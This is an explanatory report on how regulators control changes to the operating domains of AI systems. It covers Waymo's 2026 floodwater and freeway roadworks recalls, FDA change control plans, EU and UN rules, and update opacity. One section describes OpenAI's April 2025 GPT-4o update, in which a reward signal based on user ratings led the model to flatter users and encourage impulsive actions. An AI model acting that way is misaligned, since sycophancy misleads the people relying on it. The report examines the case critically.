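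The deadline for new laws is clear and easy to check. The promise about maps is weaker, since a company can have a process and still miss a street. It also doesn't include any testing, so the cars' map could show the tram line on the day it opens even if the company had never tested the cars next to a tram. The 25,000 miles don't apply either, although a new tram line may well be harder for the cars than a few extra streets of the same kind.

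A better rule would make the company check whether its safety case still holds whenever something new appears inside the zone, and tell the DMV if it doesn't. The safety case would often still hold, but a new tram line might require the company to keep its cars off a few streets for a month while it tests them.

The rules for heavy trucks are stricter. A truck may drive itself only on specified routes, and generally not on local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less. If a closure forces a truck off its route, whoever is in charge of it must check that it can legally and physically use the detour, and can't rely only on an ordinary mapping app. The truck may take another route if safety requires it to keep moving, but not just to deliver its load on time.

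### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, as two regulations under separate treaties. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States and China, and each country decides how to put it into national law. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty through which many countries accept each other's vehicle approvals.

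The Global Technical Regulation received twelve votes in favour, including those of the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain, according to *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Three countries abstained and none voted against.

Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would enter into force in about a month. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still lists the regulation as a draft and gives countries six months to object. If more than a fifth of them object, it will not take effect.

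The rules require many documents but set few numerical requirements. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities that covers the product from design to retirement. Auditors must check this system. The manufacturer also writes a safety case to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human driver. It must support the safety case with simulations, track tests and real driving, and show that the simulations are realistic enough to rely on.

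The maker has to describe the ODD in terms of its geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users, much as ISO's taxonomy does. According to Sidley, the text sets no quantitative performance requirements. For example, one rule is that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision".

After release, the maker has to monitor its vehicles, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. It must also use what it learns to update its hazard analysis. This could work well in the robotaxi company's case. If its cars kept braking hard beside the new tram tracks, the company would have to investigate why, which might lead to a narrower ODD.

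What monitoring catches depends on what counts as a problem. In the spring, according to a list of proposals from GlobalAutoRegs (2026), SAE proposed guidance under which a fault in performance is an unreasonable risk only if it poses one "within the declared ODD". This is fair to a maker that has promised nothing outside the ODD. But if an ODD excludes thick fog and the cars sometimes fail to notice that they are in it, the danger arises outside the ODD, and the maker could argue that it doesn't count. Authorities should treat recognising the boundary as part of what the system has to do. The European Commission's proposal for the same guidance is more useful because it allows authorities to test cars inside the ODD, at its edge and beyond it.

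The working group left for later several matters that all affect who may redraw an ODD, and it has three more years to deal with them. It has yet to agree on a standard way to describe an ODD, so two makers may still describe the same streets differently. It also wants to do more work on remote assistance, monitoring in practice, and software updates, including how large an update must be before it needs new approval.

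Even the definition of "other road user" is unfinished. An expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to it. Some other experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question to a later meeting. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of a framework that will need refining, which seems right.

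The rules will matter most in places where an authority approves vehicles before sale. The European Union already does this for fully automated vehicles, and requires makers to report data from vehicles in use to the approval authorities. In the United States, federal standards must be specific and objective, and Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its own regulations.

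### Britain and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives most of the decisions to the transport secretary, who authorises a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally in particular locations and circumstances. A named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. If a vehicle has nobody on board who could take over, its operator also needs a licence.

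The transport secretary can later vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, for instance because the vehicle no longer passes the test of driving safely and legally, even if only the road has changed. The Act also requires the government to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and publish reports, so the public doesn't have to rely only on the companies for this information. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of it yet.

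The Act also lets the government require traffic authorities to send details of their road rules, such as closures and speed limits, to a central digital service, which would help with the tram line. In California, the company alone is responsible for finding out about such changes. A company that runs cars in 50 towns could keep track of changes much more easily if each town had to publish them in the same format.

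Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and an authority in the relevant state separately approves the area where it will operate. The operator applies for approval of the area and must apply again to add a second town, but the vehicle doesn't need new approval as long as its existing permit covers the conditions there.

The German system handles changes in the road better than California's, because a state authority is likely to know about a new tram line before it opens and can reconsider the area without reassessing whether the vehicle is safe elsewhere. But each of the two authorities can assume that the other has checked something. The federal authority might approve a vehicle that has never encountered a tram, and the state might assume that any approved vehicle can handle one. A company that operates across the country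 also has to deal with many authorities, some of which may lack staff who can judge a safety case.

### Vehicles and medical devices compared

In both industries the maker writes the declared domain, and regulators can control how it widens much more easily than they can notice when it has gone out of date. A company needs California's permission to add night driving and, in most cases, the FDA's permission to market an adult X-ray tool for children. In the EU, an independent assessor called a notified body reviews such changes for most medical devices. But when a city builds a tram line or a hospital buys a new scanner, the declared domain can go out of date without anyone having to seek approval.

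California sets a minimum number of test miles, while medical device regulators have no general minimum number of patients. The minimum is crude, but it prevents a company from widening its operational design domain (ODD) by argument alone.

EU device makers must estimate how many people use a device and their characteristics, and California collects mileage, so both can calculate incident rates. The FDA's database and the data collected under NHTSA's order aren't enough alone to calculate a rate.

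The biggest difference between robotaxis and medical devices is how quickly a company can act. A robotaxi company can redirect its whole fleet within minutes, and California makes use of this ability in its rules. A medical device maker often has to send a letter to each hospital and depend on someone there to act on it.

| | US vehicles, federal law | Vehicles in California | US medical devices | EU medical devices |
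|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the domain | The maker | The maker, in its permit application | The maker, in its labelling | The maker, in its instructions and technical documents |
| Who approves widening | Nobody | The DMV | Usually the FDA | A notified body, for most devices |
| Who can narrow it | The maker, or NHTSA through a recall | The maker or the DMV; emergency officials for a limited time | The maker; the FDA can stop use | The maker or national authorities |
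| How fast | The maker at once; NHTSA after an investigation | Two minutes for an emergency closure; at once for an imminent hazard; otherwise 30 days' notice | The maker at once; the FDA at once if death or serious harm is reasonably probable | The maker at once; authorities set a deadline |
| On what data | Crash reports, complaints and investigations | Crash reports, mileage, stuck cars, police notices and answers to the DMV's questions | Reports of incidents and corrections, and studies the FDA orders | Incident and trend reports, regular safety updates and the maker's own monitoring |

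## Waymo's floodwater and roadworks restrictions in 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, narrowed its cars' operating domain several times in 2026, first because of floodwater and then because of roadworks on freeways. It had spent the previous year widening it. Waymo made the spring cuts itself, but the California DMV imposed one in November.

### A year of expansion

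In December 2022, Waymo's approved area in California was San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists the expansions since then. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024 and San José in March 2025. On 21 November 2025 it approved a new vehicle, the Ojai, and a much larger area that took in the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

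Waymo also needed the utilities commission's approval to carry paying passengers in the new areas. The commission reviews a passenger safety plan, which covers things like how riders find the right car and how they reach staff during a trip. It approved the plan on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks and that local governments had no say. Commission staff replied that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility and that local control was a wider policy question. Waymo had by then recalled its cars for driving into roadworks, which was also outside the staff's remit.

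The most important change came in November 2025, when Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that Waymo had already carried employees, journalists and other guests on freeways for more than a year, and had tested the cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads.

Freeway service later reached Miami and Austin. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo served five cities in November 2025 and 13 operating areas a year later (15 in other reports). The fleet also grew. A school-bus recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, and the recalls of November 2026 each covered 4,488.

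### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo restricted its cars at times and places where faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The published filing, dated 6 May, covers 3,791 vehicles.

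As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the "approved scope of operation" through weather controls and new maps, and every affected car had the change by the end of 20 April. The filing defines the recalled product as the driving system before that day's changes, so a car left the recalled group as soon as Waymo limited where and when it could drive. NHTSA replied that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

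This kind of restriction suits floods fairly well, because a company can check the forecast and knows which roads flood. But the filing gives no rainfall figure or list of roads. ISO asks for measurable boundaries, and without them nobody outside Waymo can tell whether a car driving in the rain is within its new limits.

### Roadworks in Phoenix and the Bay Area

One Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these incidents on 20 April, the day of the flood, and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. American Bazaar (2026) reports that this restriction applied only to Phoenix.

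On 18 May seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. One passenger wrote that the car sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it (SFist, 2026).

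Waymo stopped all freeway driving the next day. On 1 June its Safety Board asked for more information, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA dates the company's report to 12 June.

Unlike the flood recall, the June recall came with new software. Waymo says the update made cars better at recognising roadworks, gave roadworks more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed cars when it detected that they might already be in roadworks. Staff could also give more remote help. Installation began on 16 June, Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all the driverless cars had the update by 29 June. Passengers may have waited longer for freeway rides, since on 29 July *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) described the return as just beginning.

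### The California ban

The update didn't solve the problem. Waymo's next filing lists eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November Waymo updated its software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (filing quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

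These were probably the three cars that the DMV says entered roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the two events to 5 and 6 November. The filing's date of 9 November for the three cars seems more likely, because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places both events in the previous week.

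The DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an imminent hazard and barred them from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then said it had also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this left the fleet mainly on local roads and minor state highways.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways while Waymo works on a fix. The second concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then temporarily obstructed. Waymo had finished installing the fix for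 the second problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

The four recalls of 2026 add up to 16,638 vehicles, about 3.7 times the size of the fleet, because they mostly cover the same cars. Each recall counts the cars that had the software or limits in question, whether or not they did anything wrong.

### Had the roads changed?

Waymo's own explanation, which attributes the closed-lane recall to unusual circumstances, comes closest to blaming the conditions. Potter quotes a spokesperson calling the events "largely isolated incidents". Each closure did change the road, since a lane a car used on Monday could be full of workers on Tuesday.

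But a freeway operator should expect roadworks, because every freeway in the country has them eventually. That makes them different from a scanner update that nobody told the AI's maker about. The Phoenix closures were planned and had signs, and the Bay Area lanes had cones. Eleven incidents in 40 days are also hard to call isolated. Floods are rarer, but the car on 20 April had detected the water.

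### Had Waymo expanded too soon?

The timing suggests that Waymo's expansion might have exposed problems its tests had missed. The first incident in the filings came about five months after the public launch on freeways, in a year when the company also added cities, cars and a new vehicle. Waymo more or less conceded the point when it described the November recalls as standard steps "as we scale to more complex driving environments".

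The new territory doesn't seem to be responsible. Burlingame is on the San Francisco Peninsula, where Waymo already had permission to operate before November 2025, and Phoenix is its oldest market. A spokesperson told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that Waymo had driven on California's freeways for years before it offered public rides there. Such a long trial suggests that the launch wasn't rushed. But the trial was less useful as preparation for roadworks if a person behind the wheel took over whenever cones appeared, or if the cars seldom drove at night, when crews often close lanes.

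Outsiders also can't tell from the number of incidents whether the rate of incursions rose or fell after the June update, because the filings give no freeway mileage.

The case against Waymo is stronger for its return to freeways than for the original launch. The company resumed freeway driving nine days after it began installing the update, when some cars still lacked it. By then it knew that 13 cars had entered roadworks in two states.

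### Failure inside the domain

The filings mostly describe failures of the driving system. In the flood, the car detected the danger but responded wrongly. In the Bay Area, some of the cars may have recognised the cones but ranked them below another hazard. In June, Waymo's remedy was to change how the software recognises and ranks roadworks, which suggests that sending cars to the wrong places was not the only mistake.

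Arguing that closed lanes were never part of the domain, since no car is supposed to drive in them, wouldn't help Waymo much. California already makes companies certify that their cars can't drive themselves outside the declared domain, so a car that enters an excluded lane has failed to recognise the boundary. A company also can't really exclude roadworks from a freeway service unless its cars can detect them, because planned closures can be mapped but a crew may move its cones during the night. That is probably why the interim remedy for closed lanes was to stop using freeways altogether.

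Waymo also points to its overall safety record. It says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. If so, passengers may well be safer in a Waymo than in an ordinary taxi. But these figures are averages over all its driving without a human driver, so the cars could still be dangerous to the few people who repair freeways at night. Waymo says the 11 closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall involved no collisions or injuries. This is weak evidence of safety, since 11 incidents are too few to show that such incidents rarely hurt anyone.

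The school-bus recall is another reason to doubt that the freeway incidents were bad luck. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then set off too early. This happened on ordinary streets, not on a new kind of road. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the fix was in place.

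Failure inside the operating domain therefore best explains the incidents, and the early return to freeways helps explain why they happened again.

### Who acted first

| Incidents | First to restrict driving | How long it took | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, 20 April | Waymo | Same day | Decided after 4 days |
| Phoenix roadworks, 11 and 19 April | Waymo | At least 9 days after the first incident | Decided 58 days after the first incident |
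| Bay Area roadworks, 18 May | Waymo | 1 day | Decided after 21 days |
| Closed freeway lanes, 1 October to 9 November | California DMV | 41 days after the first incident, 2 days after the last | Filed 49 days after the first incident |

Waymo acted quickly in the spring, but in the autumn it kept its cars on the freeways while it tried to fix the software, despite eight incidents by 6 November. Those incidents may have looked minor if they came one at a time, whereas seven cars in one night were impossible to overlook. But Waymo had recalled its fleet for the same behaviour in June, so it should have set a much lower threshold for stopping. If it had paused freeway driving on 6 November, the three cars would not have been among the cones on 9 November.

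NHTSA did not act first in any of these cases. Its standing order covers crashes, and Waymo reported none in the closed lanes that autumn. A passenger's post and another driver's video made two of the incidents public.

California's power to act at once against an imminent hazard worked well, since the DMV needed only two days after the last incursion. But that power applies only within the state. Waymo did not announce its pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin until 17 November, so for six days its cars in those cities could apparently still use freeways while its cars in California could not.

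### What Waymo has to show

At the end of November Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes. The DMV says the restriction will stay until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action. To do so, Potter reports, Waymo must prove that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The DMV has not published a timeline. Waymo continues to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

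The reported conditions include no number of miles or closures and no maximum failure rate. A quiet period would be poor proof, because the incidents in the latest filing begin on 1 October, 98 days after Waymo began to return to freeways in June. A count of closures would be better. If the test cars passed 300 different closures and the specialist never had to intervene, the DMV could be about 95% confident that the cars fail at fewer than 1% of them, since

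0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 5%

Even that might not be enough. If the fleet passed 50 closures a night, a failure rate of 1% would send a car into a work zone about every other night. To show a rate below 0.1%, or about one incursion every three weeks, Waymo would need around 3,000 closures without a failure. These would have to be different closures. Seven cars made the same mistake on 18 May, so passing one closure safely 3,000 times would show very little about how the cars would handle another.

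## How a system may be changed after release

If Waymo solves its problem with closed freeway lanes, it will probably use new driving software. Similarly, the maker of a medical AI tool may respond to drift by retraining the model. This may correct the drift, but it produces a system that no regulator has approved.

Retraining a system to improve it under some conditions can make it worse under others. Suppose a hospital X-rays 70% of its fracture patients on a new machine and 30% on an old one. Its AI tool finds 70% of the fractures on the new machine's images and 90% on the old machine's. The maker retrains the tool mostly on images from the new machine, and the figures become 88% for the new machine and 80% for the old one. The overall share of fractures found rises from 76% to almost 86%, but the tool now misses twice as many fractures on the old machine's images.

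The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A maker that wants to change the device significantly generally has to file again. If the model has got worse, hospitals must either keep using it or stop using it while the maker waits for the FDA's answer.

### What goes into a change control plan

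A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can avoid this wait. The FDA authorises the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without another application. Congress added these plans to US device law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain a list of modifications, a protocol and an impact assessment, and the August 2025 version keeps these three parts.

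The list should contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A maker might plan to retrain the model on more data of the same kind, or to extend it to accept images from other scanner makes, models or software versions. For each change, the plan gives the expected performance and frequency of updates. It also states whether a person or the software will install the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

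The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect new data, keep the test data apart from the training data, retrain the model and measure the result against a pass mark chosen in advance. It can also specify a trigger for retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift. It also describes how the maker will release the update, tell users about it and monitor the device afterwards. If an update fails its test because of the change, the maker must record the failure and must not release the update.

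The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the latest version. Without the comparison to the original, a tool's sensitivity could fall from 90% to 75% over five updates if each update only had to come within three percentage points of the one before.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and then of all the changes together. For example, a retrained model and a lower threshold might each be acceptable alone but produce far too many alarms when combined.

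If the FDA and the maker can't agree on the plan, the FDA can authorise the device without it. Once the FDA authorises a plan, the maker must follow it. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

### Inside and outside the plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that analyses photographs of skin lesions to help primary care staff diagnose them. The maker validated it with one camera, but its plan allows other phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker tests two more smartphones, finds that the program performs as well as before, and updates the label without needing a new application.

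The same maker then wants to sell a version directly to patients, who would use it to decide whether to see a dermatologist. This change is outside the plan, so the maker has to apply again. Even if the model is the same, the users are different, and the plan doesn't cover what might go wrong when people without medical training act on the results.

Even a change on the list can need a new application. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for a patient group named in its plan. The maker can't obtain the right answers in the way the protocol describes, so it uses a different method. The plan no longer covers the update, even if the new model is better.

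By law, a plan can't take a device beyond its intended use. The FDA also generally wants the indications for use to stay the same, because it has difficulty judging in advance whether a device would be safe for other diseases or patients. It allows some exceptions, such as naming another device that works with the product. A maker may also plan to specialise a tool for a subgroup of the patients it already covers. IMDRF's new international guidance on software plans also assumes the intended use won't change, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

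A plan can therefore widen a declared domain to new equipment much more easily than to new groups of people. For example, the maker of an X-ray tool for adults could use a plan to add new X-ray machines, but not to extend the tool to children.

A similar plan would still be useful in a case like Grampian's, although the FDA has no authority in Scotland. Kheiron could have listed new versions of the mammography software in the plan and released a tested threshold for each. The company would still have needed enough cancer cases for the test, and somebody would have had to notice the upgrade.

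### An update to a lung-scan tool

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The original version used only the scan. Its maker, IMVARIA, added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, under a plan that the FDA had authorised along with the device. If any of these measurements is missing, the software uses the original model.

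In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, ran the original and updated versions on the same 300 patients. The original found 34 of the 83 patients with IPF, and the update found 37. Of the other 217 patients, the original wrongly flagged 29 and the update 26. The two versions disagreed about only 10 patients, and these totals imply that the update was right about 8 of them. That is encouraging, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine if the two versions were equally accurate.

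The plan didn't require the update to be better than the original, but it had to meet the same targets IMVARIA had set for the original's overall sensitivity and specificity. IMVARIA also had to show that neither figure was more than 10 percentage points below the original's. The update's sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 higher, so it passed this comparison easily. But 10 points is a generous margin for a tool that finds 41% of cases. With the same number of patients and similar variation, an update that was really three points worse would pass the comparison more than 80% of the time, though it might still miss the overall targets.

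The choice of patients limits the result even more. Their records date from 2005 to 2018, and IMVARIA had already used them to test the original version. Testing on a fixed set like this is a good way to check that an update hasn't broken anything that used to work, but it can't show whether the update has repaired drift, because the set includes no patients or scanners from after the drift began. The FDA asks makers how they will replace or supplement old data with newer data, and this may be the most important question in the protocol when an update is meant to repair drift.

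### Few devices have plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) looked for these plans among 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had one, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

A newer count, through April 2026, covers only radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 devices with plans. The FDA had cleared 22 of them in 2025, so use of the plans is growing from a low base. The plans are harder to count than they should be because the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices did not match for 9 of the 34.

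It isn't clear why so few makers use plans. Some may not intend to update their products, and others may struggle to predict which changes they will need. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Before selling such a system, its maker must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the maker didn't plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A change that the maker planned at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation doesn't count, even if the system makes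 it by itself as it learns.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be. A maker might write "periodic retraining on new data" and argue that this covers everything. The FDA's guidance would hardly allow that, since it wants each change linked to a particular test. The Act's term also has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device law, so the maker of an AI device will have to judge every update under both.

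In the EU, an outside body will review the plans for most AI medical devices, but makers of many other high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, may do the assessment themselves. Such a maker can write its own list of future changes, decide that the list is good enough and then follow it, which is much closer to self-approval than anything the FDA allows.

The EU has postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

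### Software updates in cars

The AI Act mostly leaves cars to vehicle law. Under UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, an authority certifies the carmaker's procedures for managing updates rather than approving a list of future changes. The certificate lasts up to three years. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024.

Before releasing an update, the maker must check whether it could affect any system the authority approved, or add or change a function. If so, the maker must go to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. The maker can release other updates without the authority's approval but must keep a record of them.

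The regulation also addresses a problem shared by the mammography machines and Tesla's cars, whose model names didn't show which software they were running. Software relevant to an approval can carry an identification number that an inspector can read from the car. Before an update, the maker must tell the owner what the update is for and how it will change the car's functions.

If an update fails to install, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement helps if the battery dies during installation, but not if the update installs correctly and the car then drives badly.

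The maker is the first to judge whether an update matters, and this can be difficult for AI systems. Retraining the network that a car uses to recognise pedestrians adds no function, but it could change how the car behaves on every street.

In the United States, no authority approves a car's software before or after an update. Waymo therefore needed no permission for its November update, which failed to keep its cars out of closed lanes.

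### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All these rules assume that somebody has written down what the system is for. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can write code, summarise a contract or comfort someone after a divorce. Their makers may update them every few weeks, but have no narrow declared domain against which to judge a change.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. A week later, OpenAI also reported more serious effects, including replies that fuelled people's anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

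OpenAI had trained the model using reward signals, which score its answers so that it learns to write more like the ones that score well. The company had then added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

For example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on users' ratings.

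| Weight on users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

At the higher weight the model learns to flatter, although nobody asked it to and neither reply's scores have changed.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But the trial measured roughly the same thing as the new reward signal, so it was badly suited to detecting flattery, and OpenAI's release tests included no evaluation for it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the evaluation and trial results over the testers, a decision it later called wrong.

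Late on 27 April, OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The next day it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it had kept the old version and ran the model on its own servers.

Restoring an old version of a system fixes a problem only if an update to that system caused it. In Grampian, the mammography machines had changed while Mia had stayed the same, so Kheiron had no better version to restore.

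A written plan might not have prevented the flattery either, since a pass mark protects only against failures that somebody thought to measure. The better lesson is that a company releasing to hundreds of millions of people should let a few experienced testers delay an update, even if they can't yet measure what is wrong.

Change plans also have a gap when a medical device is built on a general-purpose model, because the device maker can list its own changes but not those another company will make to the model. In an August 2026 paper, the FDA asked for advice on generative AI devices, including change management and third-party foundation models, according to Covington (2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, reports that the agency raised the idea of master files, through which a model's developer could give the FDA confidential information for several device makers to rely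 on. These would be useful only if the developer had to update the file before changing the model. The FDA's paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, but it is neither guidance nor binding.

### When users can't tell what changed

OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance. People who used ChatGPT that Friday had no way of knowing why it answered differently from the day before.

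An update can leave a person unable to explain why a system now answers the same input differently. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls this problem update opacity. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that it matters because people learn over time when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading.

An update can mislead experienced users even when it makes a system more accurate overall. Suppose a new version of a diagnostic tool raises the number of correct answers per 1,000 patients from 900 to 920. It may have done so by correcting 60 old mistakes and making 40 new ones. A doctor who knew the tool's old weaknesses will double-check cases it now gets right, and may accept the 40 new mistakes because the tool used to be reliable in such cases.

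Sometimes the maker never recorded what changed. In other cases the record is in a technical file that the doctor can't see, or the doctor can see it but has no time to read it in an emergency. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that makers set thresholds in advance and notify each group of users only when a change is large enough to affect how they should use the system. If everyone were told about every change, people would soon stop reading the notices.

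This seems right, though much depends on the thresholds. Average accuracy would be a poor measure, since in the example it rises by only two points while the tool's verdict changes for 100 patients in 1,000. A maker could instead count changed answers, which doesn't require knowing the correct ones. It could also try to limit new mistakes during training, even if that made the tool somewhat less accurate overall.

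The FDA recommends that a device's label mention its plan and describe the updates made under it. Eglovitch reports that, of the plans Dabek and colleagues found to include a way of notifying users, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions and only a third on a notice in the software. A doctor is much more likely to see a notice on the screen than a new paragraph in a manual. For general-purpose models, a simple remedy is to let businesses stay on a fixed, dated version until they have tested the next one. OpenAI does this for some models it sells to developers, but ordinary chatbot users rarely get that choice.

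### The EU code for general-purpose models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that sign must keep a model's documentation up to date and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release.

The code's safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. After release, their makers have to:

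- monitor the model for severe risks and give independent evaluators access to it;
- repeat the risk assessment if they have reason to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds, and do so before releasing any deliberate change that would undermine it;
- send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions;
- report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

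The duty to reassess before release is the closest thing general-purpose models have to a change control plan. The company doesn't need permission, and it decides whether a change is important enough to require reassessment. The code also concentrates on a few very large risks, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Of these risks, flattery most resembles manipulation, but OpenAI could easily have concluded that the April 2025 update to its chatbot's personality did not affect its safety case. It would then have been free to release the update without a new assessment.

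The code does little about update opacity, because the documentation goes to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model, not to ordinary users.

### Do approvals delay repairs, or do makers approve themselves?

Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology AI, wanted the FDA to go much further than change control plans. In October 2025 it petitioned the agency to let companies with one clearance release more detection, diagnosis and triage tools without a new application. The companies would instead have monitored the tools after sale and trained their users. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026 and suggested change control plans as a way to achieve some of the same aims, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

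In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argues that slow approval also harms patients. A hospital without enough radiologists may leave a night-time X-ray unread for hours while a useful tool waits for clearance. The company adds that makers sometimes drop findings or narrow a product's indications to satisfy the FDA, and that nobody keeps track of this. If so, some declared domains are narrower than the evidence would justify, a drawback that recall statistics can't show.

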